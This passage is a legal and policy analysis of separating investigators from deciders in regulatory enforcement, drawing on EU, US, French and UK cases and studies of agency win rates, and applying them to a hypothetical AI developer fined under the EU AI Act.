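Critics say that court review can't fully replace an independent first decision. Judges review an existing decision, and checking whether the Commission's reasoning holds together is easier than working out the answer from scratch. Pinto de Albuquerque argued in *Menarini* that if judges won't replace the authority's technical assessment with their own, the authority has the last word on the facts that matter most. Intel's case gives the argument some support, since the General Court upheld the whole decision the first time it reviewed it.

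A wrong decision also harms the company while it waits for review. A billion-euro fine makes the news on the first day, and fewer people notice a correction 13 years later. Intel complained to the General Court that the long procedure had cost it money and damaged its reputation. The judges replied that this didn't justify reducing the fine, and that the remedy for excessive delay was a separate claim for damages. Halden could win its case and still have lost customers who believed for years that it had lied about safety.

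Defenders can point out that the courts strike down decisions, including two of the largest fines the Commission had imposed at the time. They can also argue that a complete retrial after the Commission's own procedure would roughly double the delay. Competition appeals that the General Court decided in 2013 already took more than 50 months on average, according to Competition Policy International.

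The argument about delay is a good reason not to hold two full trials. It has much less bearing on whether an independent body should make the first decision, because then there would be only one full trial. The defenders' strongest point is that companies with good lawyers do win. That is reassuring for OpenAI or Anthropic, which can afford years of litigation, but a start-up might pay a €15 million fine it believes is wrong because fighting it would take too much management time.

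Review also does nothing about cases the Commission drops. If officials closed Halden's case as a favour, there would be no fine for Halden to challenge.

### A model test that nobody can repeat

The main evidence in a competition case is usually emails, contracts and sales figures, which a judge can still read years later. An AI case may depend on a test of the model. Suppose the Commission's evaluators found that Halden's model gave real help to hackers, and the Commission fined Halden on that basis. By the time the General Court hears the challenge, Halden has replaced the model twice.

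If the Commission had stored the model's weights and the full test setup, an independent expert could rerun the tests for the court. The expert would need to run them many times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the weights were gone, or the tests had relied on filters and tools that Halden had since switched off, the judges would have only the records.

The questions from *Chalkor* would still be useful. Judges could ask whether the logs match the reported score, whether repeated runs gave similar results and whether the evaluators reported all of them. They could also ask whether anyone had checked what a hacker could do with an ordinary search engine alone, since the model might have added nothing. Ignoring that comparison would resemble the Commission's failure to consider that Apple lacked alternatives to Qualcomm. The hardest question would be whether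 solving, say, 6 exercises out of 40 amounts to real help. The Court of Justice described the Commission's discretion in terms of economics, but judges would probably allow it similar discretion on this question.

*Qualcomm* is the nearest precedent for missing records. The Commission has to record what people say in interviews because nobody can repeat a phone call. Its failure to do so was one reason the court annulled the fine. The same reasoning could apply to tests on a model that no longer exists, though no EU court has yet ruled on that. If judges did extend it, a regulator whose evaluators kept no logs could lose the whole fine.

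Halden's bigger problem might be finding out what to object to. Under *Chalkor*, the company has to identify the flaw, and it can't object to discarded test runs it doesn't know about. It might not have the evaluators' raw logs or any of its own. Halden could ask the General Court to order the Commission to produce its records, but that would only help if they still existed. The Commission could solve much of this by keeping the prompts, the logs and a copy of the tested model until the last appeal ends. It would have to store the weights securely for years, because a model that can help hackers is a target for theft.

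## Evidence that investigators prejudge the cases they decide

Courts have the most to correct on review when the first decision is biased against the company. Officials who spent a year investigating Halden and then accused it of lying might read its defence with a less open mind than a newcomer would. Lawyers call this tendency prosecutorial bias, and it doesn't require bad faith. If the bias is strong, somebody else should decide the penalty, but if it is weak, bringing in a second set of people would add months to each case for little gain.

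### Why investigators might lean towards a breach

In *The Combination of the Investigative and Prosecutorial Function and the Adjudicative Function* (2004), Wouter Wils, a competition lawyer at the European Commission, gave three reasons why an authority that investigates a company in an EU competition case may be too ready to find against it.

One reason investigators may prejudge a case is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes and discounting the rest. Suppose an AI Office investigator decided early on that Halden's manager hid the bad test results. When Halden replies that the test setup was faulty, the investigator may dismiss this as an excuse and never check the setup.

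Officials may also want to justify the effort already made. If the AI Office has paid outside experts and spent a year on Halden, closing the case would make that spending look wasted. Philip Elman, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), worried that commissioners would be reluctant to dismiss one of their own complaints because doing so would look like admitting an expensive mistake.

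The last reason is that officials want to show results. Politicians and journalists can count fines, but they rarely notice when officials sensibly drop a case. In 1989, a committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) described a version of this problem, in which an agency that has asked for a bigger budget to bring important cases may find it hard to dismiss them later (recounted in Durkin, 2013, *Rates of Dismissal in FTC Competition Cases from 1950-2011*).

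These reasons don't all call for the same remedy. Confirmation bias affects the people who worked on a case, so a colleague who is new to the case should be less prone to it. But the wish to show results can affect anyone whose budget or reputation depends on the agency's success, including that colleague.

In *The Compatibility with Fundamental Rights of the EU Antitrust Enforcement System* (2014), Wils argued that after *Menarini* the European Convention on Human Rights gave no grounds for abandoning the EU system. This is compatible with his earlier argument about bias, because judges can accept a system that makes many mistakes if they are able to correct them.

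### How prosecutors change once they have charged someone

Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, tested Swedish prosecutors for confirmation bias by showing them the same kind of evidence at different stages of a case. Before deciding whether to prosecute, the prosecutors could argue against their own suspicions, and while deciding they were still reasonably balanced. After pressing charges, they leaned towards confirming guilt. Sixty law and psychology students who did the same exercise leaned towards the guilt of arrested suspects at every stage.

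Under the AI Act, Halden can answer the accusations only after the Commission issues its preliminary findings, the equivalent of a charge. If AI Office staff behave like the Swedish prosecutors, they will be more open to Halden's side before it knows the accusations than when its written reply arrives.

The comparison isn't perfect. Some of the change may simply be prosecutors doing their job, since a prosecutor who has charged someone is supposed to argue for a conviction and leave the decision to a court. Commission officials know they must reach a decision themselves, which might make them more careful. But they have also spent far more time on a real case than anyone spends on an experiment, so they have more effort to justify. The experiment makes prejudgment plausible in a body like the Commission, but it doesn't show how often such a body would fine the wrong company.

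### The SEC's "home court"

The best-known figures on real cases come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, let the SEC seek fines from almost anyone before its own administrative law judges. Previously, it could seek fines there only from registered firms and people, such as stockbrokers, and had to sue in court to fine anyone else. For several years after 2010, the SEC could choose between its own judges and a federal court for many cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* in 2024, the Supreme Court removed most of that choice for cases seeking fraud penalties.

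The SEC's judges are its employees, but they don't investigate or bring cases, so they have no past effort of their own to justify. If they favour the SEC, the more likely reason is loyalty to their employer or a procedure that makes it hard to defend a case. A defendant who loses can appeal to the SEC's five commissioners, who authorised the case, and then to a federal appeals court.

In 2013, the SEC lost several trials in court, and its new enforcement director said it would bring more cases in-house. Critics suspected it of looking for friendlier judges. Government Executive's *The SEC's 'Home Court' Advantage* (2015) cites a Wall Street Journal count in which the SEC won 90% of contested cases before its own judges and 69% of those in federal court. The Journal later extended the count to September 2015 and got 86% and 70%, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

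Defendants quoted the figures in lawsuits, two bills in Congress drew on them, and half of the comment letters on the SEC's proposed new rules of procedure cited the Journal. A retired SEC judge had also alleged in the newspaper that the agency's judges were biased in its favour. The SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, looked into the allegation and reported in January 2016 that there was no evidence for it, according to the law firm Burr. That finding concerns the judges' conduct and doesn't explain the gap between the two win rates.

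### How a fair judge can produce the same gap

An agency can win much more often before its own judges than in court even if both are equally fair. Suppose it wins 90% of its strong cases and 50% of its weak ones, whoever decides them. If it takes 100 contested cases to each, and more of the cases before its own judges are strong, it will win more often there.

| Where the agency brings the case | Strong cases | Weak cases | Total wins |
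|---|---|---|---|
| Its own judges | 90 cases, 81 wins | 10 cases, 5 wins | 86 of 100 |
| Court | 50 cases, 45 wins | 50 cases, 25 wins | 70 of 100 |

These are the Journal's updated percentages, and in this example no judge favours the agency. The whole gap comes from the choice of cases.

Settlements can have the same effect even if the agency starts with the same mix of strong and weak cases in both places. Suppose it brings 50 strong and 50 weak cases before its own judges. It offers cheap settlements in the weak cases, and 45 of those defendants accept, while 5 defendants in the strong cases settle. That leaves 45 strong cases and 5 weak ones, and the agency can expect to win 43 of them, or 86% again.

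Equal win rates also don't prove that both places are fair. Say the agency takes 75 strong and 25 weak cases to court and wins 80 of them. It takes 50 strong and 50 weak cases to its own judges, who favour it in the weak ones. There it wins 45 of the strong cases and 35 of the weak ones, which also makes 80. The totals match, but a court would have cleared ten more of the defendants in those 50 weak cases.

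### What the SEC's cases looked like

Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, checked whether the SEC's two sets of cases were alike. She studied 8,021 defendants whom the SEC accused of breaking securities law in a first proceeding, drawn from enforcement actions filed in fiscal years 2007 to 2015. Of the defendants whose cases had ended, about three-quarters had settled and only 283, or 3.6%, had gone through a full trial or hearing.

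Velikonja found that the gap the Journal reported between the SEC's win rates before its own judges and in federal court depended largely on which case outcomes were counted. Judges can decide a case by summary judgment, without a trial, when no important facts are in dispute. Federal courts decided 357 defendants' cases that way, and the SEC won 344 of them. The SEC's own judges decided only seven defendants' cases that way. Velikonja could get close to the Journal's figures only by leaving out summary judgments while counting cases that courts had dismissed against the SEC's wishes.

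| How the case ended | SEC wins in court | SEC wins before its own judges |
|---|---|---|
| Full trial or hearing | 105 of 127 (83%) | 139 of 156 (89%) |
| Summary judgment | 344 of 357 (96%) | 7 of 7 |
| Dismissal against the SEC's wishes | 0 of 29 | No cases |
| All of these | 449 of 513 (88%) | 146 of 163 (90%) |

A gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Excluding 80 summary judgments that rested on a criminal conviction or guilty plea lowers the SEC's success rate in court only to 85%.

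The SEC's success depended far more on the kind of case than on whether a court or the agency's own judges heard it. The SEC lost more than 40% of its contested insider-trading cases and almost 30% of those about false company accounts, but fewer than 10% of the others. It took most of the insider-trading and false-accounts cases to court. Against broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers, it did slightly better in court (23 wins out of 24) than before its own judges (53 out of 60). It also did slightly better in court against investment advisers.

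One of Velikonja's comparisons does favour the critics. The SEC sometimes drops a case it no longer expects to win, and it did so with 47 defendants in court but only one before its own judges. If these count as losses, the SEC's success rate falls to 80% in court and stays at 89% in-house, a statistically significant difference. But she did not know why the SEC dropped about 20 of these cases, and when she left them out, the difference was no longer significant in the analysis that controlled for the type of case. The SEC also filed nearly eight times as many contested cases in court, so it had many more there to drop.

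Velikonja couldn't measure how strong each case was, so she didn't claim to have shown that the SEC's judges were fair. She pointed out that if the SEC was sending weaker cases to its own judges, similar win rates would suggest that the judges favoured it.

Choi and Pritchard (2017), in *The SEC's Shift to Administrative Proceedings*, studied cases against public companies outside the financial industry. After the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC brought fewer of these cases in court and more in-house, and the in-house cases tended to be weaker and less likely to attract media attention. Choi and Pritchard interpreted this as the SEC getting the most penalties and good publicity from its limited resources.

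The two papers together don't show that the SEC's judges helped it win weak cases, because their samples are too different. Only about 4% of SEC enforcement actions targeted public companies, according to Velikonja, and many of the defendants in her contested cases were individuals.

Other research shows that the SEC didn't split its cases between court and in-house proceedings at random. The accounting scholar Xin Zheng studied SEC actions against public companies and their managers between 2010 and 2015, and summarised the results in *A Tale of Two Enforcement Venues* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). The SEC was about 35% more likely to take fraud cases to court and 28% more likely to take bribery cases there. It was also more likely to keep a case in-house when its chair had met more often with the defendant's representatives in Congress. Politics may therefore have affected the mix of cases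 in each venue as well as their strength.

In *An Empirical Study of the Record of the SEC's ALJs*, Zaring defends the judges without relying on win rates. He read five years of their opinions, compared them with the record of securities cases in court and concluded that the judges were unbiased. Reading opinions is a better way to spot prejudgment than counting wins, because a reader can see whether the judge answered the defence. But it can't show what defendants would have argued with more time or more access to evidence.

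### Prejudgment in cases that settle

If a company thinks the decider has already made up its mind, it may settle, and its case then won't appear in a count of contested decisions. *Legal Outcomes and Home-Court Advantage* (Helland and Vojta, 2023) uses text analysis to sort SEC cases by how likely the Dodd-Frank Act was to affect them, then compares how outcomes changed for the two groups. It estimates that the SEC's new power under the Act made defendants 30 percentage points more likely to settle, 36 points more likely to receive a non-monetary penalty, and 24 points less likely to have to pay.

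Some defendants may have settled because they expected to lose before the SEC's judges. Velikonja mentions reports that the SEC had threatened people with in-house proceedings if they wouldn't settle. But defendants who were less likely to pay money may instead have got a better deal, perhaps because the SEC could offer one more cheaply in-house. The estimates show that the choice of decider changed the bargaining, but not that the bargains were unfair.

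A similar effect could appear in EU cases against AI developers. A start-up that expects the Commission to stand by its preliminary findings might offer commitments early, even if it thinks it has done nothing wrong. If the Commission accepted them, no statistics would show that the start-up had doubted it would get a fair decision.

### Commissioners who vote twice

The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law, resembles the European Commission more closely than the SEC's judges do, because its commissioners both accuse and decide. They work with the staff while they build a case, as Balto (2013) describes, and meet the company before voting on whether there is "reason to believe" that it broke the law. If they vote yes, an administrative law judge holds a trial. The same commissioners then hear any appeal and can replace the judge's view of both the facts and the law with their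 own.

Joshua Wright, a former FTC commissioner, wrote in 2016 that the agency had ruled for itself in 100% of its cases over the previous three decades. Maureen Ohlhausen, who was still a commissioner and had an obvious interest in the answer, responded with *Administrative Litigation at the FTC* (2016), a study of the 145 in-house cases that the commissioners decided between January 1977 and July 2016. They dismissed 41 of the 143 cases in which they ruled on liability, or 29%. The dismissal rate was 40% in competition cases and 9% in consumer cases.

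Not all of those dismissals show that the commissioners were willing to admit a mistake. They dropped 18 of the 41 cases for other reasons, such as a change in the law or new circumstances, and rejected 23, or 16% of the total, on the merits. In the three decades Wright referred to, they rejected five on the merits, most recently in 1995. His claim was therefore wrong, but it would have been right if he had limited it to the last two decades.

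Durkin counted competition decisions from 1950 to 2011 and found that the commissioners dismissed 19% of them on the merits, but none of the 20 they decided from 2000 to 2011. If they had kept dismissing cases at that average rate, there would have been only about a 1.5% chance of no dismissals in those 20 decisions. Either the cases or the way the commissioners judged them had probably changed.

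Ohlhausen thinks the FTC's cases got better. In the 1970s and 1980s, competition law was moving towards closer economic analysis, and courts often found the FTC's arguments out of date. The agency later brought fewer cases and appears to have chosen them more carefully. On appeal, courts upheld half of the liability findings it made from 1977 to 1996, two-thirds of those from 1997 to 2006 and all of those from the following decade. If the commissioners had been approving bad cases, the courts would probably have overturned more of them.

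This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because appeals courts accept the FTC's view of the facts if substantial evidence supports it, even if the judges would have seen the facts differently. A company that lost because the commissioners misjudged a disputed fact could therefore lose again on appeal. When a court upholds an FTC decision, that is stronger evidence that the FTC got the law right than that it got the facts right.

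The commissioners' treatment of their own judge is more revealing. They overruled him much more often when he had ruled against the FTC's staff, overturning 19 of the 35 dismissals they reviewed (54%) but dismissing only 11 of the 95 cases in which he had found a breach (12%). Ohlhausen correctly uses the 54% to show that reversals were less common than critics suggested, but the gap between the two figures is what we would expect if the commissioners prejudged cases. The gap doesn't prove prejudgment, because the staff can choose not to appeal a loss, so the dismissals that reach the commissioners may include an unusually large share of the judge's mistakes.

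Court rulings can help to settle whether the FTC's commissioners or their judge was right. Courts upheld the FTC in 64% of the 47 appeals on liability in which the commissioners had agreed with the judge, but in only 43% of the 14 in which they had overruled the judge to find a breach. This fits the idea that the commissioners were more likely to be wrong when they overruled the judge, but with only 14 such cases, the gap could also be due to chance.

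### Does it matter if the same people decide?

Ohlhausen's data allow a more direct test, because FTC commissioners can change during a case. If people are reluctant to drop their own accusations, a majority that voted for a complaint should be less likely to dismiss it than a majority of newcomers. She found instead that the original majority dismissed 33% of cases and a different majority dismissed 27%. She suggests this is partly because early dismissals over a change in the law or the facts tend to happen while the original commissioners are still in office.

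Durkin, who counted only dismissals on the merits, got a different answer. She studied the Eisenhower, combined Kennedy and Johnson, and Reagan administrations, each of which had taken over from the other party. Commissioners dismissed 23% of the cases they had inherited from the other party, compared with 14% of those begun under their own administration. Most of the difference came from the Kennedy and Johnson years, when the figures were 19% and 6%. Under Eisenhower and Reagan, the gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

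This could mean that people find it easier to drop somebody else's accusation. It could also mean that a Democratic commission disagreed with a Republican one about competition policy, in which case the newcomers weren't more impartial but had brought different prejudices. Neither study can separate these explanations, since a change of party changes the people and their politics at the same time.

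Turnover among FTC commissioners used to mean that the majority that began a case rarely decided it. In Ohlhausen's study, a different majority decided 92% of the cases begun between 1967 and 1976. The ABA committee that defended the FTC in 1989 found this somewhat reassuring. Cases then lasted 28 months on average, and the committee reasoned that a commissioner might have left or reconsidered by the end. The FTC has since sped up its procedure, and in the decade to 2016 the same majority began and finished 90% of cases. If a European or American AI regulator decided cases within a year, the people who accused Halden would nearly always still be there to judge it.

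### A law that split the jobs

In 1947, the US Congress created something close to a natural experiment on this question when it passed the Taft-Hartley Act. The National Labor Relations Board decides whether employers or unions have broken labour law, and its members were originally responsible for both bringing and deciding cases. The Act gave the power to bring cases to a general counsel, whom the president appoints separately, and left the members to decide them.

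The legal scholar Richard Posner used the change to test for prejudgment in a 1972 article on the behaviour of administrative agencies. If the members had been prejudging their own cases, they should have dismissed more once somebody else was bringing them. He found little sign that the split had made a difference, though he had been sceptical of agencies on this point. In a 1969 article that Ohlhausen quotes, he wrote that it was too much to expect people of ordinary character to judge impartially the cases they had started.

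His result is some of the best evidence against the bias theory, because it compares the same agency with and without the split. But the choice of cases is a problem here too, because an independent general counsel who has to persuade the members may bring only strong cases. That could keep dismissals low even if the members have become more open-minded. The Act also made some union conduct illegal for the first time, so the Board was judging different accusations after 1947.

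### What an AI regulator's record could show

An AI regulator will probably decide few penalty cases in its first years, so its win rate will be very weak evidence of whether it prejudges them. Suppose the Commission issues preliminary findings against five developers and fines all five. A completely impartial body that clears one developer in five on average would still fine all five about a third of the time, so the record would not show that the Commission never changes its mind, as critics will say. Even over 12 cases, the impartial body would clear no one about 7% of the time.

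Researchers also can't compare the Commission's decisions with another body's, because under the AI Act only the Commission can make the first decision on a fine for a provider of general-purpose models. The SEC's critics could at least compare its own judges with the federal courts. Court reversals would show some of the Commission's mistakes, but only those that a company had the money and patience to challenge.

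The Commission could make the question easier to answer by publishing what happened to each accusation between the preliminary findings and the final decision. If the developer's reply regularly led it to drop or narrow accusations, that would be good evidence that officials were still open to persuasion. Ohlhausen reasons the same way when she points out that the FTC's commissioners removed some allegations, counts or defendants in 21 of the 102 cases in which they found a breach. The Commission might start adding weak accusations just to drop them, but readers who could see its reasons would probably notice.

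A better test would be to have outside reviewers decide a sample of closed cases again from the files, without knowing the outcomes. The reviewers would need the developers' confidential documents, so the Commission would have to bind them to secrecy. If they regularly cleared developers whom the Commission had fined, prejudgment would be a likely explanation. The choice of which cases to bring couldn't explain the difference, since the reviewers and the Commission would have judged the same files.

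## Separating investigators from deciders inside one agency

An agency can keep its cases in-house and still reduce the risk of prejudgment by choosing deciders who did not help build them. This should weaken confirmation bias, though the deciders may still want their agency to look successful. How well the separation works depends heavily on who appoints the deciders, who may talk to them and who drafts the decision, and agencies handle these details quite differently.

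| Agency | Who brings the charge | Who decides | Who appoints the deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC (US securities) | The five commissioners | A judge employed by the SEC, then the commissioners on appeal | The commissioners appoint the judges, and the president appoints the commissioners |
| AMF (French markets) | The board | A 12-member enforcement committee | France's two highest courts choose four members and the economy minister eight |
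| CNIL (French privacy) | The CNIL's president | A penalty committee | The CNIL's 18 members elect it from among themselves |
| FCA (UK financial conduct) | The Regulatory Decisions Committee, on the investigators' recommendation | The same committee, with extra members | The FCA's board |
| CMA (UK competition) | A senior official | A case decision group | A committee of senior CMA staff |
| California's privacy agency | Enforcement staff, once the agency finds probable cause | The agency's board, after a hearing judge proposes a decision | The governor chooses two of the five board members, and the attorney general and the two houses' leaders one each |

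### The American rule and its exception

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the rules for federal agencies that decide cases after a formal hearing. Under the text in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case can't advise on the decision in that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, a federal appeals court said the rule was meant to minimise the unfairness of having one agency investigate, prosecute and decide cases.

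An administrative law judge usually hears the evidence and writes the first decision. The judge works for the agency but can't be supervised by its investigators. The judge also can't consult anyone on a disputed fact unless every party has notice and a chance to take part. If a federal AI agency charged Halden under these rules, the evaluator who reran the cyberattack tests could testify at the hearing, where Halden's lawyers could question her, but she couldn't explain the results to the judge in private.

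When the SEC's commissioners hear an appeal, the Adjudication Group, a group of lawyers in the general counsel's office, advises them and helps write the opinion. These lawyers send the commissioners confidential memos, while the enforcement staff have to file briefs like any other party. The SEC described this arrangement in a statement that the U.S. Department of Justice (2022) sent to the Supreme Court.

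The rule against investigators advising on the decision doesn't cover agency heads, so SEC and FTC commissioners can vote to charge a company and later hear its appeal. It also doesn't cover applications for initial licences. If Congress required developers to get a licence before releasing a model, this part of the Act wouldn't stop the staff who had tested the model from advising on whether to grant the licence.

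The U.S. Supreme Court allowed one body to both investigate and decide a case in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, for practising under another name, letting an unlicensed doctor operate and splitting fees. It held closed hearings, where his lawyer could attend but not cross-examine witnesses. It then announced that it would decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court thought Larkin was entitled to an independent decision-maker and stopped the board.

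The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. Justice Byron White wrote that anyone making Larkin's argument has to overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity" in the officials who judge, and show that, given how people actually think, the risk of bias is too great to allow. White compared the board to a judge who signs an arrest warrant and later presides over the trial. The opinion also relied on a 1948 case about cement prices, in which some FTC commissioners had said that a pricing system was illegal before hearing from the companies that used it. The companies had been free to bring evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and the Court didn't assume that the commissioners' minds were closed.

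Commissioners are less like judges than they seem, because they are responsible for the agency's record, while a judge who signs a warrant isn't responsible for the success of the police. Voting to charge may also make commissioners less open to the defence, as pressing charges did with the Swedish prosecutors.

The Court called the issue of combining the jobs "substantial" and observed that Congress had chosen everything from complete separation to almost none. It didn't say that combining them was wise. After the lower court's ruling, the medical board had changed its procedure, giving each new case to one member to investigate and keeping the others away from the investigation. That is probably the least burdensome form of internal separation, since the board loses only one vote in each case.

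### How the separation failed at the SEC

The SEC's separation of investigators from deciders broke down because its secretary's office kept the commissioners' papers in databases that the enforcement division could access. Enforcement support staff were collecting the division's memos for its files and also picked up some of the Adjudication Group's memos. They emailed these to one another and uploaded many to a system that all enforcement staff could open.

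The SEC disclosed the problem in April 2022, when it reported on two cases already in federal court. According to the SEC (2023), the staff had also opened memos specific to 28 other pending matters, and general procedural memos that applied to 61 more. The memos came from the commissioners' legal advisers, although many accounts describe them as judges' memos. The people known to have opened them were mostly support staff.

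The SEC's reviewers interviewed more than 250 current and former staff and analysed over 25 million rows of access logs. They found no evidence that anyone assigned to the 28 matters had read a memo on a case before the commissioners voted on it. In 23 of these matters, the enforcement division filed nothing between the first access and the vote, and in the other five it filed only on unrelated points. In the case against the fund manager George Jarkesy, seven of the nine memos only recommended giving the commissioners more time to issue their opinion.

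Some contacts were with more senior staff. An enforcement supervisor in New York received memos on four matters by email, though only after the commissioners had voted. The secretary's office also sent senior enforcement officials 13 weekly reports that included some information about the advisers' recommendations.

On June 2, 2023, the SEC dropped 42 cases affected by the breach. They included cases against two people at the centre of a cheating scandal at the accounting firm KPMG, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Mix-Up Leads It to Drop Cases Tied to KPMG Cheating, Cochran* (2023). In a separate order, the SEC granted requests to lift industry bans in at least 46 other cases.

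In Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, a lawyer who was suing the SEC compared the breach to a criminal prosecutor having secret access to a court's internal advice. The lawyer also pointed out that the SEC had called the dismissals discretionary and hadn't ruled on any individual case. The reviewers were SEC staff working under the general counsel, who also oversees the Adjudication Group, although an outside consulting firm helped with the forensic work. The logs support their conclusion, but it would have been more convincing from an outsider.

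An AI agency would be more exposed to this kind of leak, because its deciders might need to run tests as well as read memos. Suppose their technical adviser reruns part of the Halden evaluation on the agency's shared servers. Investigators who could see the job queue would know which tests worried the deciders, and could write their next brief to address those worries. The adviser would need separate accounts, storage and logs, and preferably separate servers.

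### The rulings that changed French agencies

A company can win at the European Court of Human Rights without proving that anyone was biased, if it had objective reasons to doubt the decider's impartiality, and appearances count. The court applied this test in *Dubus S.A. c. France* (2009) to a regulator that had not clearly separated its investigating and deciding roles.

In 2000, France's Banking Commission inspected Dubus, an investment firm in Lille, and opened disciplinary proceedings based on the inspector's report. The commission's president sent the firm six accusations. The commission's secretariat, which carried out inspections on the commission's instructions, then replied in writing to the firm's defence. In 2001 the commission formally reprimanded the firm. The French government argued that the secretariat was separate and that its head left the room before the members deliberated.

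The court found that Dubus could reasonably have thought that the same people had prosecuted and judged it. French law didn't clearly say who performed which role, and the Banking Commission had decided to bring the case, written the accusations and imposed the punishment. Dubus also couldn't get the kind of court review that led the court to rule for Italy in *Menarini* two years later. French law treated the commission as a court when it punished firms, so the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, heard only a limited appeal on points of law.

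France replaced the Banking Commission in 2010 with an authority that had a separate penalty committee. In December 2011, the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks whether French laws comply with the constitution, struck down the old Commission's rules for failing to separate prosecution from judgment. It then considered the same question for other regulators, and its next two rulings give a good idea of how much separation is enough.

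The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2012-280 QPC du 12 octobre 2012* rejected a challenge to the competition authority by Canal Plus and Vivendi. The authority's investigators work for a chief investigator, the *rapporteur général*, who hires them and controls their spending. The economy minister appoints the chief investigator. The authority's members can open a case on their own initiative only if the chief investigator proposes it, and in those cases the investigators can't attend the deliberations.

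The telecoms regulator failed the same test in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2013-331 QPC du 5 juillet 2013* (2013). Its director general started penalty cases by sending the company a formal notice. The regulator's president appointed and supervised the director, who also attended the members' deliberations. The law nominally separated charging from judging, but the director had no independence from the members who judged.

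The ruling took effect at once and applied to every pending case, so the regulator lost its power to punish. Marie-Hélène Fabre, a member of the National Assembly, later raised the loss with the government in *Question écrite n° 58222*. A government order restored the power in 2014. Idoux (2020), in *Question prioritaire de constitutionnalité et régulation économique*, wrote that the stricter demand for impartiality had seemed to destabilise France's economic regulators. If a legislature splits an AI agency only on paper, the agency could also lose its penalty power, possibly during a major case.

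### The AMF and the CNIL

The AMF's board brings cases, and an almost entirely separate enforcement committee decides them. The committee's chair appoints a member as *rapporteur* to examine the case and report on it, and the other members decide it without the rapporteur after a public hearing. A board member can attend the hearing to support the accusations but can't join the deliberations. The committee writes its own decision and can reject the board's case, and the board can appeal if it thinks the committee was too lenient.

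The CNIL, the privacy authority, is less strict about membership, since all its deciders come from the 18-member body that runs it. Its president decides whether to bring a case and picks a *rapporteur* from among the members who aren't on the penalty committee, but can't chair that committee. Under the statute, quoted in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2025-1154 QPC du 8 août 2025* (2025), the *rapporteur* may speak at the hearing but takes no part in the deliberations. The committee can hear CNIL staff, so technical experts who worked on the investigation can still explain it.

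In a case against the marketing company Solocal, the CNIL's president appointed the *rapporteur* on June 17, 2024, according to the CNIL (2025). The report reached the company a month later. Solocal replied in September, the *rapporteur* answered in October, and Solocal replied again in November. The committee's decision is dated May 15, 2025. Solocal was able to reply twice in writing to a *rapporteur* who had no vote on the decision. The EU's AI regulation guarantees only one written reply, which goes to the people preparing the decision.

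The separation hasn't stopped the CNIL from imposing large fines. In 2025 it fined Google €325 million and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million for breaking cookie rules, according to The Brussels Times' *French watchdog fines Google and Shein for cookie law violations*. It issued both decisions on the same day, and the law firm Hogan Lovells calculated that they made up 98% of the total value of the CNIL's fines that year. In January 2026 it fined the phone company Free Mobile €27 million and its sister company Free €15 million after a data breach, according to Bossi Malafosse's *CNIL sanctions Free Mobile and Free for various breaches of the GDPR*. In October it fined two companies in the retail group Fnac Darty €7 million, according to the CNIL's *Sanctions*.

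The full committee imposed 16 of the CNIL's 83 penalties in 2025, and its chair or another member, acting alone, imposed the other 67, according to the CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). The CNIL introduced this simplified procedure in 2022 for easier cases. An ordinary staff member acts as *rapporteur*, the fine can't exceed €20,000 and the CNIL doesn't publish the decision. The person who decides the case still isn't the one who brought it, but the decision takes up one member's time instead of six members' time.

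Separating the two jobs hasn't ended the legal challenges. In August 2025, the Conseil constitutionnel struck down part of the CNIL's procedure because the law didn't require the CNIL to tell companies of their right to stay silent. It postponed the ruling's effect until October 1, 2026, but required the CNIL to give the warning in the meantime. The CNIL is also preparing for new duties under the AI Act, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*. Some AI cases in France may therefore go through the CNIL's split procedure, while the Commission continues to decide cases against providers of general-purpose models.

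### Britain's committees

British law requires less separation than French law. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, at least one of the people who decide a penalty must have had no direct part in establishing the evidence. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) goes further in contested cases, largely because its predecessor lost a dispute with an insurer.

That predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, had fined Legal & General £1.1 million over its sales of mortgages linked to investment policies. The company took the case to an independent tribunal, which in 2005 upheld part of the case, criticised the regulator's process and later cut the fine to £575,000. The regulator had a Regulatory Decisions Committee, but it depended on the regulator's own staff. After a review that year, the committee got its own lawyers and support staff, and investigators had to disclose to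 the company under investigation whatever they told the committee about the substance of the case.

The committee's members come from finance and other backgrounds, and only the chair is an FCA employee. After the formal accusation, they can't discuss the case with the investigators unless the company is present or has a chance to respond. The committee works with its own lawyers to settle the text of the decision. A company that disagrees can take the case to an independent tribunal, which hears it afresh.

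The committee itself approves the warning notice, the FCA's formal accusation, so the members who consider the defence may already have found the accusation convincing. The FCA responds to this weakness by adding members who haven't seen the case before. That helps, although the new members have to argue with colleagues who already know the file.

To act faster, the FCA narrowed the committee's role in 2021. Senior FCA staff took over most decisions to refuse or cancel a firm's authorisation, restrict its business or start court proceedings, while the committee kept decisions on contested penalties. This division makes sense if restrictions are urgent and fines aren't. But a restriction can hurt a firm more than a fine, and restrictions now get less independent scrutiny inside the FCA.

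The Competition and Markets Authority has its own senior officials, rather than outsiders, decide cases. One official oversees the investigation and decides whether to issue formal accusations. A case decision group, usually three people, then reads the company's reply, hears from the company in person, and decides whether there was a breach and what the fine should be. The official who issued the accusations can't join the group.

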